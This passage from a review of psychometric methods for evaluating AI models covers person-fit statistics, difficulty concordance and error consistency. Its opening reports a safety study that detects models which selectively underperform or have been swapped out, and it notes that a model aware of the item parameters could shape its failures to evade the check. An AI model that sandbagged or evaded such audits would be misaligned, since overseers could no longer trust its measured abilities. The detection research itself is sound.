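To detect that a model has been replaced with another of similar ability, the auditor also needs stored answers. Of the 8,911 pairs of models the researchers compared, 41 were too close in ability for a 40-item test to separate on any benchmark. Those pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. When the researchers collected new answers to 500 items from 16 model services and matched them to stored ones, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

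The detection rates for selective changes are high, but each comes from about 30 runs. A result of 28 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to 97%. With a 10% false-positive rate, most flags can also be false when real cases are rare. If 50 out of 1,000 models changed their behaviour selectively, l_z would flag about 45 of them and 95 honest models, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false.

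Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that prompted models are probably easier to catch than models trained to evade the test. A model that knew the item parameters could produce a pattern of failures that matches an ordinary model with a different ability, and its l_z would then be normal.

### Weak models and medical questions

Person-fit statistics can also detect unusual patterns that nobody planted. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 language models 1,100 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 11 topics. They kept the 645 questions that seemed to measure a single ability within their topic, fitted a 2PL to each topic, and calculated Zh for each model on each topic. They flagged values below −1.96, which would include 2.5% of ordinary patterns if Zh followed a standard normal distribution.

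When a model's ability on a topic was more than one standard deviation below average, its answer pattern was more likely to be anomalous, with a strongly negative Zh. Some patterns from average and strong models also fell below the cutoff, so Zh doesn't simply duplicate the ability score. Most of the weak models' flagged patterns had at least three right answers on very hard questions, which fewer than 20% of the models had solved.

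Luo and colleagues attribute these successes to "format brittleness", meaning that a model's answers depend on a question's surface form rather than on knowledge. Guessing may explain many of them. The 2PL has no guessing floor, so it treats correct guesses on hard questions as misfit. A model guessing on twelve four-option questions would get three right on average, however hard they were. Refitting the data with a floor fixed at the guessing rate would show how much misfit remains.

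Some of the mistakes on easy questions may come from the grading. The weakest model, a version of CodeLlama tuned for programming, got 9.6% of the easy questions right and 13.7% of the medium ones, while random guessing on four-option questions would average 25%. Models had to reply with a single letter, and unreadable replies counted as failures, so this model may often have failed to follow the format rather than chosen a wrong answer.

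People with low scores also tend to show more misfit. Mousavi, Tendeiro and Younesi (2016), in *Person fit assessment using the PerFit package in R*, examined the intelligence-test answers of 430 Iranian high-school students. The person-fit statistic H^T, on which higher values mean better fit, correlated at 0.54 with the students' test scores. The extra misfit among weak language models alone is therefore not evidence that they fail in an inhuman way.

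Luo and colleagues also grouped the questions by difficulty and looked for models that did better on a harder group than on an easier one. OpenAI's Codex Mini, which ranked third overall, got 88.5% of the "extremely easy" questions right and 98.1% of the "easy" ones. A 2PL can predict this pattern, which resembles Model B's, if the easiest questions discriminate less sharply. When discrimination varies, Guttman errors can also count against a model even though the 2PL predicts them, whereas l_z takes the variation into account.

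### What can cause misfit

A low l_z means that a response pattern is improbable under the item response model, but it does not identify the cause. In human ability tests, the causes include guessing, cheating and taking a different approach to the questions, according to *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*. AI systems can produce low values for several other reasons. For example, a strong model might imitate a weak one but still use its knowledge of hard items.

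One possibility is contamination, which means that some test items were in the model's training data. The model may then pass hard items it has memorised and miss easier ones it has not. *DualEval* (2026) tested whether a fitted statistical model can expose this by changing some wrong answers to right ones in existing benchmark data and looking for results much better than the fit predicted. This worked better when the fit came from the original data than from the contaminated data, which is a good reason to keep old results.

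A wrong answer key can make a strong model's pattern of errors look abnormal on a person-fit statistic, because the model scores 0 when it answers the item correctly. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models to search seven benchmarks for items with wrong keys. They fitted each item twice, once assuming that a very strong model would always match the key and once assuming that it never would, and treated the key as suspect if the second version fitted better. According to a check by other AI models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys.

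Wrong answer keys can also expose an unusual model, because skill at the task does little to explain agreement with them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a system that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel point out that we can't tell which from the responses alone.

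A poor judge produces misfit even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models again, the median model's scores changed on 2.8% of items in a benchmark with a stable automatic judge. On TruthfulQA, where the judge applies a threshold to a measure of text similarity, the median model's scores changed on 25% of items. Some of that gap may come from the questions, but a small change in an answer's wording can easily move its similarity score across the threshold.

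The responses may also reflect a second ability. The best next step is usually to read the items with the most negative terms in l_z. If they share a topic, a second ability is likely. If similar models also miss them, the items may be flawed. If the model's written answers are right, the judge or the answer key is wrong. Contamination is harder to establish, but an analyst can reword the hard items that the model passed and check whether it still passes them.

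### Problems with the estimates

The formula for l_z requires the test-taker's true ability, but analysts have only an estimate, usually from the same answers they are checking. They choose the estimate that makes those answers as probable as possible, so strange patterns look a little less unusual than they should. As a result, l_z varies less than the normal curve predicts, and the usual cutoffs flag too few test-takers.

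Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it in a simpler form. The corrected statistic, l_z*, replaces the variance of l with a smaller one:

$$\mathrm{Var}^*(l) = \mathrm{Var}(l) - \frac{\left[\sum_i P_i'\,\ln\frac{P_i}{1 - P_i}\right]^2}{I(\theta)}$$

P′ is the slope of the item's curve at the estimated ability, and I(θ) is the test's information about ability. For Rasch items, P′ is P(1 − P) and I(θ) is the sum of these slopes. In the six-item example, the terms for easy and hard items cancel, so the correction is zero. On the ten-item test, the correction lowers the variance from 2.46 to 2.01 and moves Model B's value from −5.5 to −6.1.

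The safety study may show the same effect. On a normal curve, a cutoff of −1.28 flags 10% of test-takers, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to use −0.87 because the genuine models' values were less spread out. Taking the cutoff from genuine models avoids relying on the normal curve, but it assumes that those models were behaving normally.

Misfit can also make the ability estimate unreliable. Mousavi and colleagues describe two people who each pass five of ten items under a 3PL. The first passes the five easiest and gets an estimated ability of 0.26, close to the true value of 0. The second passes the five hardest, and no ability explains the pattern well. The likelihood is almost flat at its peak and favours very low abilities, because under the 3PL, successes on hard items can be lucky guesses. Any l_z based on such an estimate is doubtful.

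The item parameters have a similar weakness. In *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, Braeken and van Laar (2025) point out that analysts normally estimate these parameters from data that include the misfitting people. If half the language models in a sample have memorised the same hard items, the estimated difficulties of those items will be too low, and passing them will look normal. To address this, Braeken and van Laar fit the ordinary and aberrant patterns together, as two groups in one statistical model.

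### Short tests

On a short test, missing an easy item may not be enough to flag a test-taker. Suppose someone misses the easiest of the six items, passes the next three and misses the last two. Their l_z is −1.3, which is above the 5% cutoff of −1.64. If the test had four items at each difficulty instead of one, the same pattern would give an l_z of −2.6, low enough to be flagged. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* notes that U3, a statistic that weights Guttman errors by difficulty, is also unreliable on brief tests.

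The normal curve also poorly approximates how often extreme values occur on short tests. It implies that a value of −6.0 occurs about once in 800 million tests. But someone who fits the Rasch model perfectly and passes three of the six items will pass exactly the three hardest about one time in 15,000.

l_z* can also raise too many false alarms. Sinharay simulated test-takers whose answers fitted a 3PL model, so every flag was a mistake. At a cutoff meant to flag 1% of them, a common version of l_z* flagged 1.7% on a 12-item test and 1.3% on a 72-item test. Changing the ability estimate and dropping an adjustment that Sinharay shows is unnecessary reduced the 12-item rate to 1.2%.

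AI benchmarks usually have enough items to avoid the worst of this problem. In one part of the safety study, cutting the test from 196 items to 100 barely changed the results. Having too few items is more of a problem when an evaluation consists of a few long tasks, or when an analyst splits a benchmark into small topics.

### Fitting a norm made of people

Most of the AI studies above use a norm built from AI systems' answers, which can reverse the conclusion about a model. If every model in the sample resembled Model B, the fitted difficulties could be the exact reverse of the human ones. Model B's l_z would then be +1.2, and the l_z of Model A, which fails where people fail, would be −5.5.

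*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes a method that treats a language model as one imaginary person with a particular ability. For each item, it compares the model's probability of choosing the right answer with the probability that a curve estimated from people predicts for that ability. Probabilities give more information per item than a single right or wrong answer, but they have to be read from the model directly or estimated from many repeated runs.

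Compared with a human norm, a model can also stand out for being too regular. Song and Hong measured this with infit, a related statistic that is low when answers are more predictable than the Rasch model implies. On questions about mobile devices, 53% of simulated respondents had an infit below 0.70, compared with 37% of real ones. The gap was smaller on computer skills, at 43% against 38%. With only seven questions per scale, low values are common even among people, so only the difference between the groups is informative.

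## Comparing a model's failures with what people find difficult

A model shows difficulty concordance if it fails more often on items that people find harder. Measuring this requires only one number per item for human difficulty, not an item response model, so researchers can do it even on exams for which only the error rate on each item is public. The result depends heavily on which proxy for human difficulty they use.

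### Where measures of human difficulty come from

The most direct measure of how difficult people find an item is the share who get it wrong. The error rates in *KCSAT-ML* come from EBSi, a Korean education platform that collects answers from a large share of candidates right after each year's college-entrance exam. These rates describe only people who had prepared for that exam, and we can't tell from them whether an item is hard for everyone or only for weaker candidates.

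If nobody has collected human error rates, researchers can use features of the item that track how much effort a person needs. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, counted the carries in an addition and the letters in an anagram. For geography questions they used how little known a city is, and for text-editing tasks they combined the length of the text with the number of character changes needed. A program can compute these features for thousands of new items. But the features capture only part of the difficulty, since a short anagram of a rare word may be harder than a long one of a common word.

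Researchers can also estimate difficulty from people's expectations. Zhou and colleagues asked participants how likely people were to fail at various items, and used the answers to convert every feature to a common scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35, meaning participants expected about 35% of people to get it wrong. Expectations matter because people use them to decide which tasks to give a model, but people can misjudge how well others would do. For long tasks, researchers usually measure how long people take.

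The choice of difficulty measure affects the results. In *KCSAT-ML*, when models answered without reasoning, human error rates explained 27% of the variation in their average accuracy across items, and the examiners' point values explained 15%. With reasoning, the figures fell to 18% and 5%. The point values were at a disadvantage in this comparison because every item was worth either 3 or 4 points.

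### Correlation and slope

Suppose that the share of people who miss an item on the ten-item test rises from 5% for item 1 to 95% for item 10, in steps of 10 points. Write h for the human error rate on an item and m for the model's. Two common measures of concordance are the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's error rates and the correlation r:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, m)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} \qquad r = \text{slope} \times \frac{\mathrm{SD}(h)}{\mathrm{SD}(m)}$$

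The slope is how many points the model's error rate rises for each one-point rise in the human error rate. The correlation measures how closely the items lie to the line. The table adds two models to the earlier pair. Model C fails exactly as often as people on every item, and Model D fails a tenth as often.

| | Average error | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 1.27 | 0.80 |
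| Model B | 30% | −1.27 | −0.80 |
| Model C | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model D | 5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Model D's errors follow human difficulty perfectly, but its slope is only 0.10 because it rarely fails, which limits how much its error rate can rise with difficulty. A shallow slope is therefore not evidence that a strong model fails on items people find easy.

Correlations can also be misleading. The values for Models C and D assume that the researcher knows each model's true error rate on every item, but a single run gives only a right or wrong answer. On a long test with the same spread of human error rates, one run per item would lower the expected correlation to 0.57 for Model C and 0.13 for Model D. Averaging the results of 13 independent models like Model D would raise the expected correlation to only 0.43. A correlation of 0.3 can therefore mean either that a model's failures have little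 to do with human difficulty or that they follow human difficulty closely but are rare.

### Errors on easy items before reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA and the open research project BLOOM. The five benchmarks covered addition, anagrams, the locations and sizes of cities, multiple-choice science, and practical text tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Models did worse on items that people expected to be harder, and the correlation was high for every model family on every benchmark except BLOOM on addition.

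No model family had a range of easy items that it answered reliably across the benchmarks. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, once the researchers discounted guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The only reliable range was in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

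Newer models in the study also refused fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. This would matter less if users caught the errors, so Zhou and colleagues asked a second group of participants to judge whether the models' answers were right. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both simple to check, were the only questions on which the models made few errors and the participants overlooked few of them.

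Items at the easy end of this scale are harder than they sound. Most participants were not experts, and even unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18. Accuracy is also averaged over 15 wordings of each request, so a wording that suited a model badly could lower its accuracy on an easy item. None of the 32 models used tools or the long step-by-step reasoning that is now standard.

### What reasoning changed on Korean exam questions

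*KCSAT-ML*, from June 2026, covers many models that reason. Its core is 339 mathematics questions, each with an official error rate, from exams held between 2014 and 2025. The researchers ran models once asking for only the final answer and once giving them room to reason. For some model families, the second run used a separate version trained for reasoning.

| Items | Share of people who missed them | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy with reasoning |
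|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (148) | up to 50% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| Medium (113) | 51–75% | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| Hard (78) | 76–100% | 25.3% | 58.6% |

These figures are averages over models. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 37 points on easy and medium items and 33 points on hard ones, so the same groups remained harder for the models. The best models made so few errors that their accuracy barely differs between groups. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% at its highest reasoning setting, so it had no dangerous range among this exam's easy or hard questions. EBSi doesn't publish error rates for the 2-point questions, which are the easiest, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether weaker models have a safe range there.

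The researchers also fitted a line to each model's errors. Here are some of the slopes:

| Model | Slope, answer only | Slope with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HCX-Seed-Omni-8B | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

*KCSAT-ML* sorts these results into three regimes. In the "no-reasoning" regime, a model fails on most items whatever their difficulty, so the line is fairly flat. In the "human-aligned" regime, the slope is close to 1 and the model makes somewhat more errors than people. In the "below-cohort" regime, the slope is under 0.4 and the model makes fewer errors than people throughout. Reasoning moves weak models from "no-reasoning" to "human-aligned", and strong models from "human-aligned" to "below-cohort".

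Much of this movement would occur even if the same items stayed hardest for each model. The slope is zero for a model that fails on every item or on none, so it can be near 1 only at intermediate failure rates. The regimes also overlap. A slope of 0.63 counts as no-reasoning for Qwen3-VL-4B before it reasons and as human-aligned for HCX-Seed-Omni-8B after it reasons.

The published intercepts are hard to reconcile with the models' scores. The line for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning has a slope of 0.01 and an intercept of −3.8, which implies an error rate below zero at every level of human difficulty, but its accuracy in the same analysis is 98%. A least-squares line must pass through the average error rate, so either the intercepts are wrong or they measure something else. The models' total scores are better evidence that they make fewer errors than people.

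Extra reasoning occasionally turned a right answer into a wrong one. This happened with Qwen3-VL-32B on 11 of the 204 items that fewer than 60% of people missed. It usually solved these 11 when it answered immediately and usually failed them when it reasoned first. On one item from 2019, which 38% of candidates missed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the correct answer, 4, at its low reasoning setting. At the higher setting, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 16 or 4√13 in all five runs. Such reversals are rare compared with the gains from reasoning, but users would not expect these errors.

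The amount of reasoning tracked human difficulty more closely than the models' failures would suggest. Models wrote about 102 more tokens for each extra percentage point of human error. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that gpt-oss also wrote more on problems people find hard when those problems were well within its ability. As reasoning increased, the problems that were hard for the model matched those that were hard for people less closely. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations from before it answered predicted its failures better than human difficulty did.

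### An index of where the gains fall

A model's final score doesn't show whether reasoning helped on easy or hard items. *KCSAT-ML* proposes an index for this, Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain (DRG). It starts from the share of items in a group on which the model's error rate is higher than people's. If a model misses an item in four runs out of five, it underperforms people when 40% of them missed that item, but not when 90% did. Call this share U, with H for hard items and E for easy ones:

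$$\mathrm{DRG} = (U_H^{\text{before}} - U_H^{\text{after}}) - (U_E^{\text{before}} - U_E^{\text{after}})$$

"Before" and "after" refer to turning reasoning on. A positive value means that underperformance fell more on hard items than on easy ones. Suppose two models start from the same point and reasoning helps them in different places:

| | Hard, before | Hard, after | Easy, before | Easy, after | DRG |
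|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.25 | +40 points |
| Model Q | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 points |

Model P has a higher index than Model Q, even though Model P now does worse than people mostly on easy items, like Model B, and Model Q does worse mostly on hard ones, like Model A.

This contradicts the opening diagram of *KCSAT-ML*, which compares two models that each get seven answers out of ten right. The diagram gives +18 to the model that fails where people fail and −4 to the one that fails on easy items. The formula doesn't imply that order, and with equal starting points it tends to produce the reverse. The paper's robustness check also suggests the reverse. Across 17 model families, the index correlated at −0.81 with the change in slope, so errors tended to become less tied to human difficulty in families with a high index.

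Even when the index is high, the remaining errors may be mostly on hard items. If U falls from 1.0 to 0.3 on hard items and from 0.5 to 0.1 on easy ones, the index is +30 points, but most of the remaining underperformance is on hard items. The index measures the change in U, so it can't show where the remaining underperformance is without the starting values. Comparing the two "after" shares directly shows whether the model now fails where people fail.

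The paper's main text mostly defines the index correctly, as a measure of where gains occur, and the values differ between models with similar scores. GPT-5.1 scored 93.2% and has an index of +18, while GPT-5 scored 94.1% and has an index of −4. The paper also describes Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as similar in accuracy, but they are a weaker example because their best scores with reasoning were 31.9% and 49.3%.

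### Medical exams and word puzzles

Outside mathematics, a question's difficulty for people usually has a positive but modest correlation with its difficulty for models. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) had access to 7,485 non-public questions and results from 119,878 exam sittings. On text questions, the rank correlation (which compares only the order of the items) between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.318 on the exam students take after their second year and 0.333 on the one after their fifth.

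The researchers also compared the questions that were hardest for students with those that were hardest for models. A question counted as hard for students if at most 30% of them got it right, and as hard for models if at least two of the strongest models missed it.

| | Second-year exam | Fifth-year exam |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 3,227 | 3,244 |
| Hard for students | 128 | 197 |
| Hard for models | 93 | 323 |
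| Hard for both | 12 | 40 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 4 | 20 |

The overlap is small, but it is two to three times what chance would produce. Frontier models got between 96% and 99% of the student-hard questions right. GPT-5.4's errors were still about twice as common where students struggled, as it missed 4.1% of the student-hard questions on the fifth-year exam and 2.0% of all text questions. With only one answer per question from each model and so few errors, the correlation would be low even for a model like Model D.

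Five language models gave broadly similar descriptions of samples of the mismatched questions. In the fifth-year exam, questions hard only for models tended to be about the appropriate next step in a realistic situation, sometimes with a legal or ethical side, while questions hard only for students tended to require recalling a specific test, disease or treatment. No human classified the questions, and the five models were among those tested, so the pattern is a hypothesis at best. It is plausible because a model trained on a huge amount of text should have its largest advantage over a student in recalling narrow facts.

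Correlations are similar for word puzzles, a very different kind of item. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested 39 configurations of models from three families on 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players form as many words as they can from seven letters. They compared the models with 10,000 human players per puzzle. The rank correlation between how often people and models missed a word ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. With so many players, noise in the human error rates can't explain much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

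About 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. The mismatch was similar for "loll" and "acai". The models have learned these words, so Tuck and Verma suggest that they fail to produce words with unusual letter patterns when no context prompts them. Word length also affected the models more than the players. Players' success fell by a factor of 1.3 between four-letter words and words of seven letters or more, whereas the models' fell by a factor of 1.5 to more than 71.

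The players had some advantages. The puzzle offers optional hints, including the number of remaining words by first letter and length. "Data" also appeared in five of the 58 puzzles, so regular players may have learnt to look for it.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports a higher correlation. Across its 160 items, the share of models that solved an item correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, after adjustment for prompt length. Pooling models removes some of the noise from single answers, but the items probably matter too, because pooled results on the medical exams gave a correlation about half as high.

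At the other extreme, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 items on tasks such as counting faces or connected regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six frontier models, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Together with the near-perfect results on exams, these scores suggest an update to what Zhou and colleagues found. Strong models now make very few errors across large areas, but the kind of task predicts those areas better than human difficulty does.

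### Asking models what students find hard

Collecting human error rates is slow and expensive, so a model that could estimate them would be useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to judge the difficulty of 4,183 questions from a US medical licensing exam, a set of English reading tests and the two parts of the SAT, a US college-entrance exam. Each question had a difficulty rating from field tests with real students. The models received the correct answers, so they only had to judge difficulty.

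The average rank correlation with student difficulty was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical exam to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The models agreed with one another more than with the students, and they underestimated the difficulty of most questions.

Li and colleagues then asked the models to judge each question from the viewpoint of a weak, average or strong student. Averaging these judgements with the original ones raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. Some of that gain may come from averaging several noisy guesses rather than from the role-play.

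Besides asking the models to judge difficulty, Li and colleagues tested whether they got the same questions wrong as students. They had the models answer the questions and fitted a Rasch model to the results. The resulting difficulty estimates matched student difficulty even less well than the models' explicit judgements did. Many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models, so the models' answers contained little information about how to rank those questions by difficulty.

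A model can rank questions roughly correctly by difficulty and still misjudge how difficult they are. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, compared ten models' difficulty estimates with the official values for 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The best models achieved a moderate rank correlation but systematically underestimated difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) gives an example in which models answered questions as simulated students. The resulting difficulty estimates had a typical error of 1.90 logits, on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. If those difficulties were spread evenly, estimating 0 for every item would have produced a typical error of 1.15.

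### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and models

All these comparisons place people and models on a single scale of difficulty. Psychometricians call a test measurement-invariant if its items relate to ability in the same way in both groups. If a person and a model of equal ability have different chances of success on an item, that item shows differential item functioning. For example, if an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 2 for models, a person with an ability of 1 gets it right 73% of the time, and a model with the same ability 27%.

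If every item were two logits harder for models than for people, the answers would look the same as if the models were two logits less able. An analyst can detect only how the extra difficulty varies between items. The analyst therefore has to assume that some items, known as anchors, work the same way for models and people, and measure the other items against them.

Images in the German medical exams are a likely case of differential functioning. On the second-year exam, students answered 71.2% of text questions and 64.3% of questions with images correctly, a drop of about 0.3 logits. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99.3% to 82.5%, or about 3.3 logits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99.6% to 97.3%, or 2.0 logits. These conversions from average scores are rough, but a forecast based on ability estimated from the text questions would still be far too optimistic for the questions with images.

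A change of format can have a similar effect. Many of the candidates' error rates in *KCSAT-ML* come from multiple-choice questions, but the models had to supply the answer and couldn't guess from the options. *KCSAT-ML* found the same general pattern on the 136 questions that never had options, though across model families the index on those questions correlated at only 0.72 with the index on the full set.

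When researchers score models with item parameters estimated from people, they assume that those parameters also apply to models. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, scored models this way on ENEM, which uses a 3PL with official parameter values for every question. OpenAI's o1 got 91.7% right and o3-mini 90.5%, and their estimated abilities were almost identical, at 2.25 and 2.24.

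Taschetto and Fileto also fitted a statistical model with separate abilities for four subjects to candidates' answers. Both o1 and o3-mini scored 97.8% in human sciences, equivalent to one miss in 45 questions, but their estimated abilities in the subject were 2.06 and 2.56. With so few errors, this gap of half a standard deviation can depend on which question each model happened to miss, and it is meaningless if that question works differently for models than for people.

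*Position*, which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, describes the standard check, which is to estimate the item parameters separately from people's and models' answers and test whether the two sets differ. But for some exams, such as Korea's, the only public results for individual items are error rates, which aren't enough to fit an item response model. The sample of models may also be small, and many of the models may be closely related, so a test may find no significant difference only because it has too little data to detect one.

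Abilities can also be related differently in models than in people. *CogBattery* (2026) gave psychological tasks to 54 models and compared the results with those of human groups. Scores on working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 across models, and noisy scores can't explain the difference, because the models' scores were highly repeatable. A high score on one working-memory task is therefore some evidence that a person will do well on another, but much weaker evidence that a model will. For another pair of tasks, the correlation was 0.44 across models and 0.06 in people. Larger models tended to do better in general, which can create correlations between tasks that have little else in common.

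## Error consistency: whether two systems miss the same items

Difficulty concordance compares a model's failures with error rates averaged over many people. Error consistency compares two individual test-takers, either of which can be a model or a person, and measures how often they get the same items right and the same items wrong. Two good systems agree on most items simply because both are usually right, so the measure discounts the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. The formula is Cohen's κ (kappa), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960 and which researchers also use for agreement between judges:

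$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}} \qquad p_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Here p_obs is the share of items on which both systems are right or both are wrong, p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies, and p_exp is the agreement expected if their errors were independent.

Suppose two systems each miss 20 of 100 items, and 12 of those items are the same for both. Each system also misses 8 items that the other gets right, so they disagree on 16 items and agree on 84. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items and share only four errors. κ is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

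A κ of zero means the two systems agree no more often than they would by chance, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different items. Models A and B from the ten-item test have a κ of −0.43, the lowest value possible for two systems that are each right 70% of the time.

### What counts as a high value

κ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. If one system is right on 95% of items and the other on 70%, they can share at most 5 errors per 100 items. Even with that complete overlap, they disagree on the other 25 items that the weaker system misses. Observed agreement is 75%, chance agreement is 68%, and κ is only 0.22. If one system makes no errors at all, κ is zero whatever the other does. A model that overtakes people will therefore tend to look less like them, even if every mistake it still makes is one that people make too.

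Even at equal accuracy, a κ of 1 isn't a realistic target, because people don't miss identical items. If two people fit the Rasch model and both have the ability estimated for a score of 7 on the ten-item test, their expected κ is only 0.28 on a long test with the same spread of difficulties. They find the same items hard, but which of those items each person misses is a matter of chance. Model A, which misses only the hardest items, would have an expected κ of 0.46 with either person, higher than the κ between the two people. A model's κ with people is best compared with the κ between people on the same items, and a model can exceed that value if its errors follow item difficulty more regularly than a person's do.

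### Vision models and people

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to test whether image-recognition networks work the way human vision does. Two systems that use the same strategy should fail on the same images. Shared errors don't prove a shared strategy, however, because different strategies can also fail on the same images.

People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The networks classified the same images. Many of the images were odd on purpose: line drawings, black silhouettes, and "cue conflict" pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the cue conflict pictures, the results were:

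| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has a brain-inspired design, and its developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. It made almost the same errors as ResNet-50, a standard network, and its errors were no closer to a person's than ResNet-50's were. Two networks with quite different architectures reached an error consistency of 0.793 on the line drawings.

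Before publication, two NeurIPS reviewers of *Beyond accuracy* (2020) questioned its conclusion that people and networks use very different strategies. One noted that people were far more accurate than the networks on these images, which earlier researchers had designed to be easy for people and hard for networks. The difference in κ was also largest where the difference in accuracy was largest. The other reviewer asked whether people and networks might share a strategy but start from different encodings of colour, so that they would find different images difficult. The published paper includes ordinary photographs, on which people and networks are both about 96% accurate. This addresses the difference in accuracy, but only two people viewed those photographs, and errors were rare.

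*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) later reported a much larger comparison of 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 human responses. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, but they still missed different images than people did. Noisy Student, the most accurate model at 83%, had a κ of only 0.169 with people. CLIP, trained on 400 million images and their captions, was 71% accurate and had the highest κ, 0.281.

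More accurate models also had a higher κ with people on five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve. The ceiling on κ would produce part of this pattern by itself. People were more accurate than the models on the five sets, so a better model was closer to human accuracy and had a higher ceiling. On the other twelve, models were already more accurate than people, so further improvement widened the accuracy gap and lowered the ceiling.

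Training data seemed to matter more than architecture. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different network trained on the same photographs, but only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on stylised versions of those photographs. On silhouettes, the two values were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn shortcuts from their training data, such as a texture that usually goes with one kind of object, and then fail on the same images when those shortcuts stop working.

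Newer models have narrowed the gap to people, partly for a surprisingly simple reason. The table shows results on the same 17 sets from Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*:

| | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
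| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |

Researchers had turned Imagen, an image generator, into a classifier, and some thought that learning to generate images had made its errors more human. But Imagen shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues removed detail from the images they gave OpenCLIP, an ordinary classifier, its errors became more human than Imagen's without retraining. Blurring closed half of the remaining gap between Imagen and people.

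The blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which raises the ceiling on κ. That can't be the whole explanation, because Imagen already had 71% accuracy and a lower κ. A filter based on 1979 measurements of human vision gave almost the same κ, 0.365, so the result doesn't come only from choosing the best blur for this benchmark. The eye and the first stages of visual processing discard fine detail when an image appears only briefly, so the blurred model probably receives something closer to what people saw. This supports the reviewer who had suspected that a low κ can come from differences in the input as well as from how a system classifies it.

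Wolff and colleagues also calculated the highest κ that a system could reach on this benchmark at each level of accuracy. This limit peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

### κ as copying

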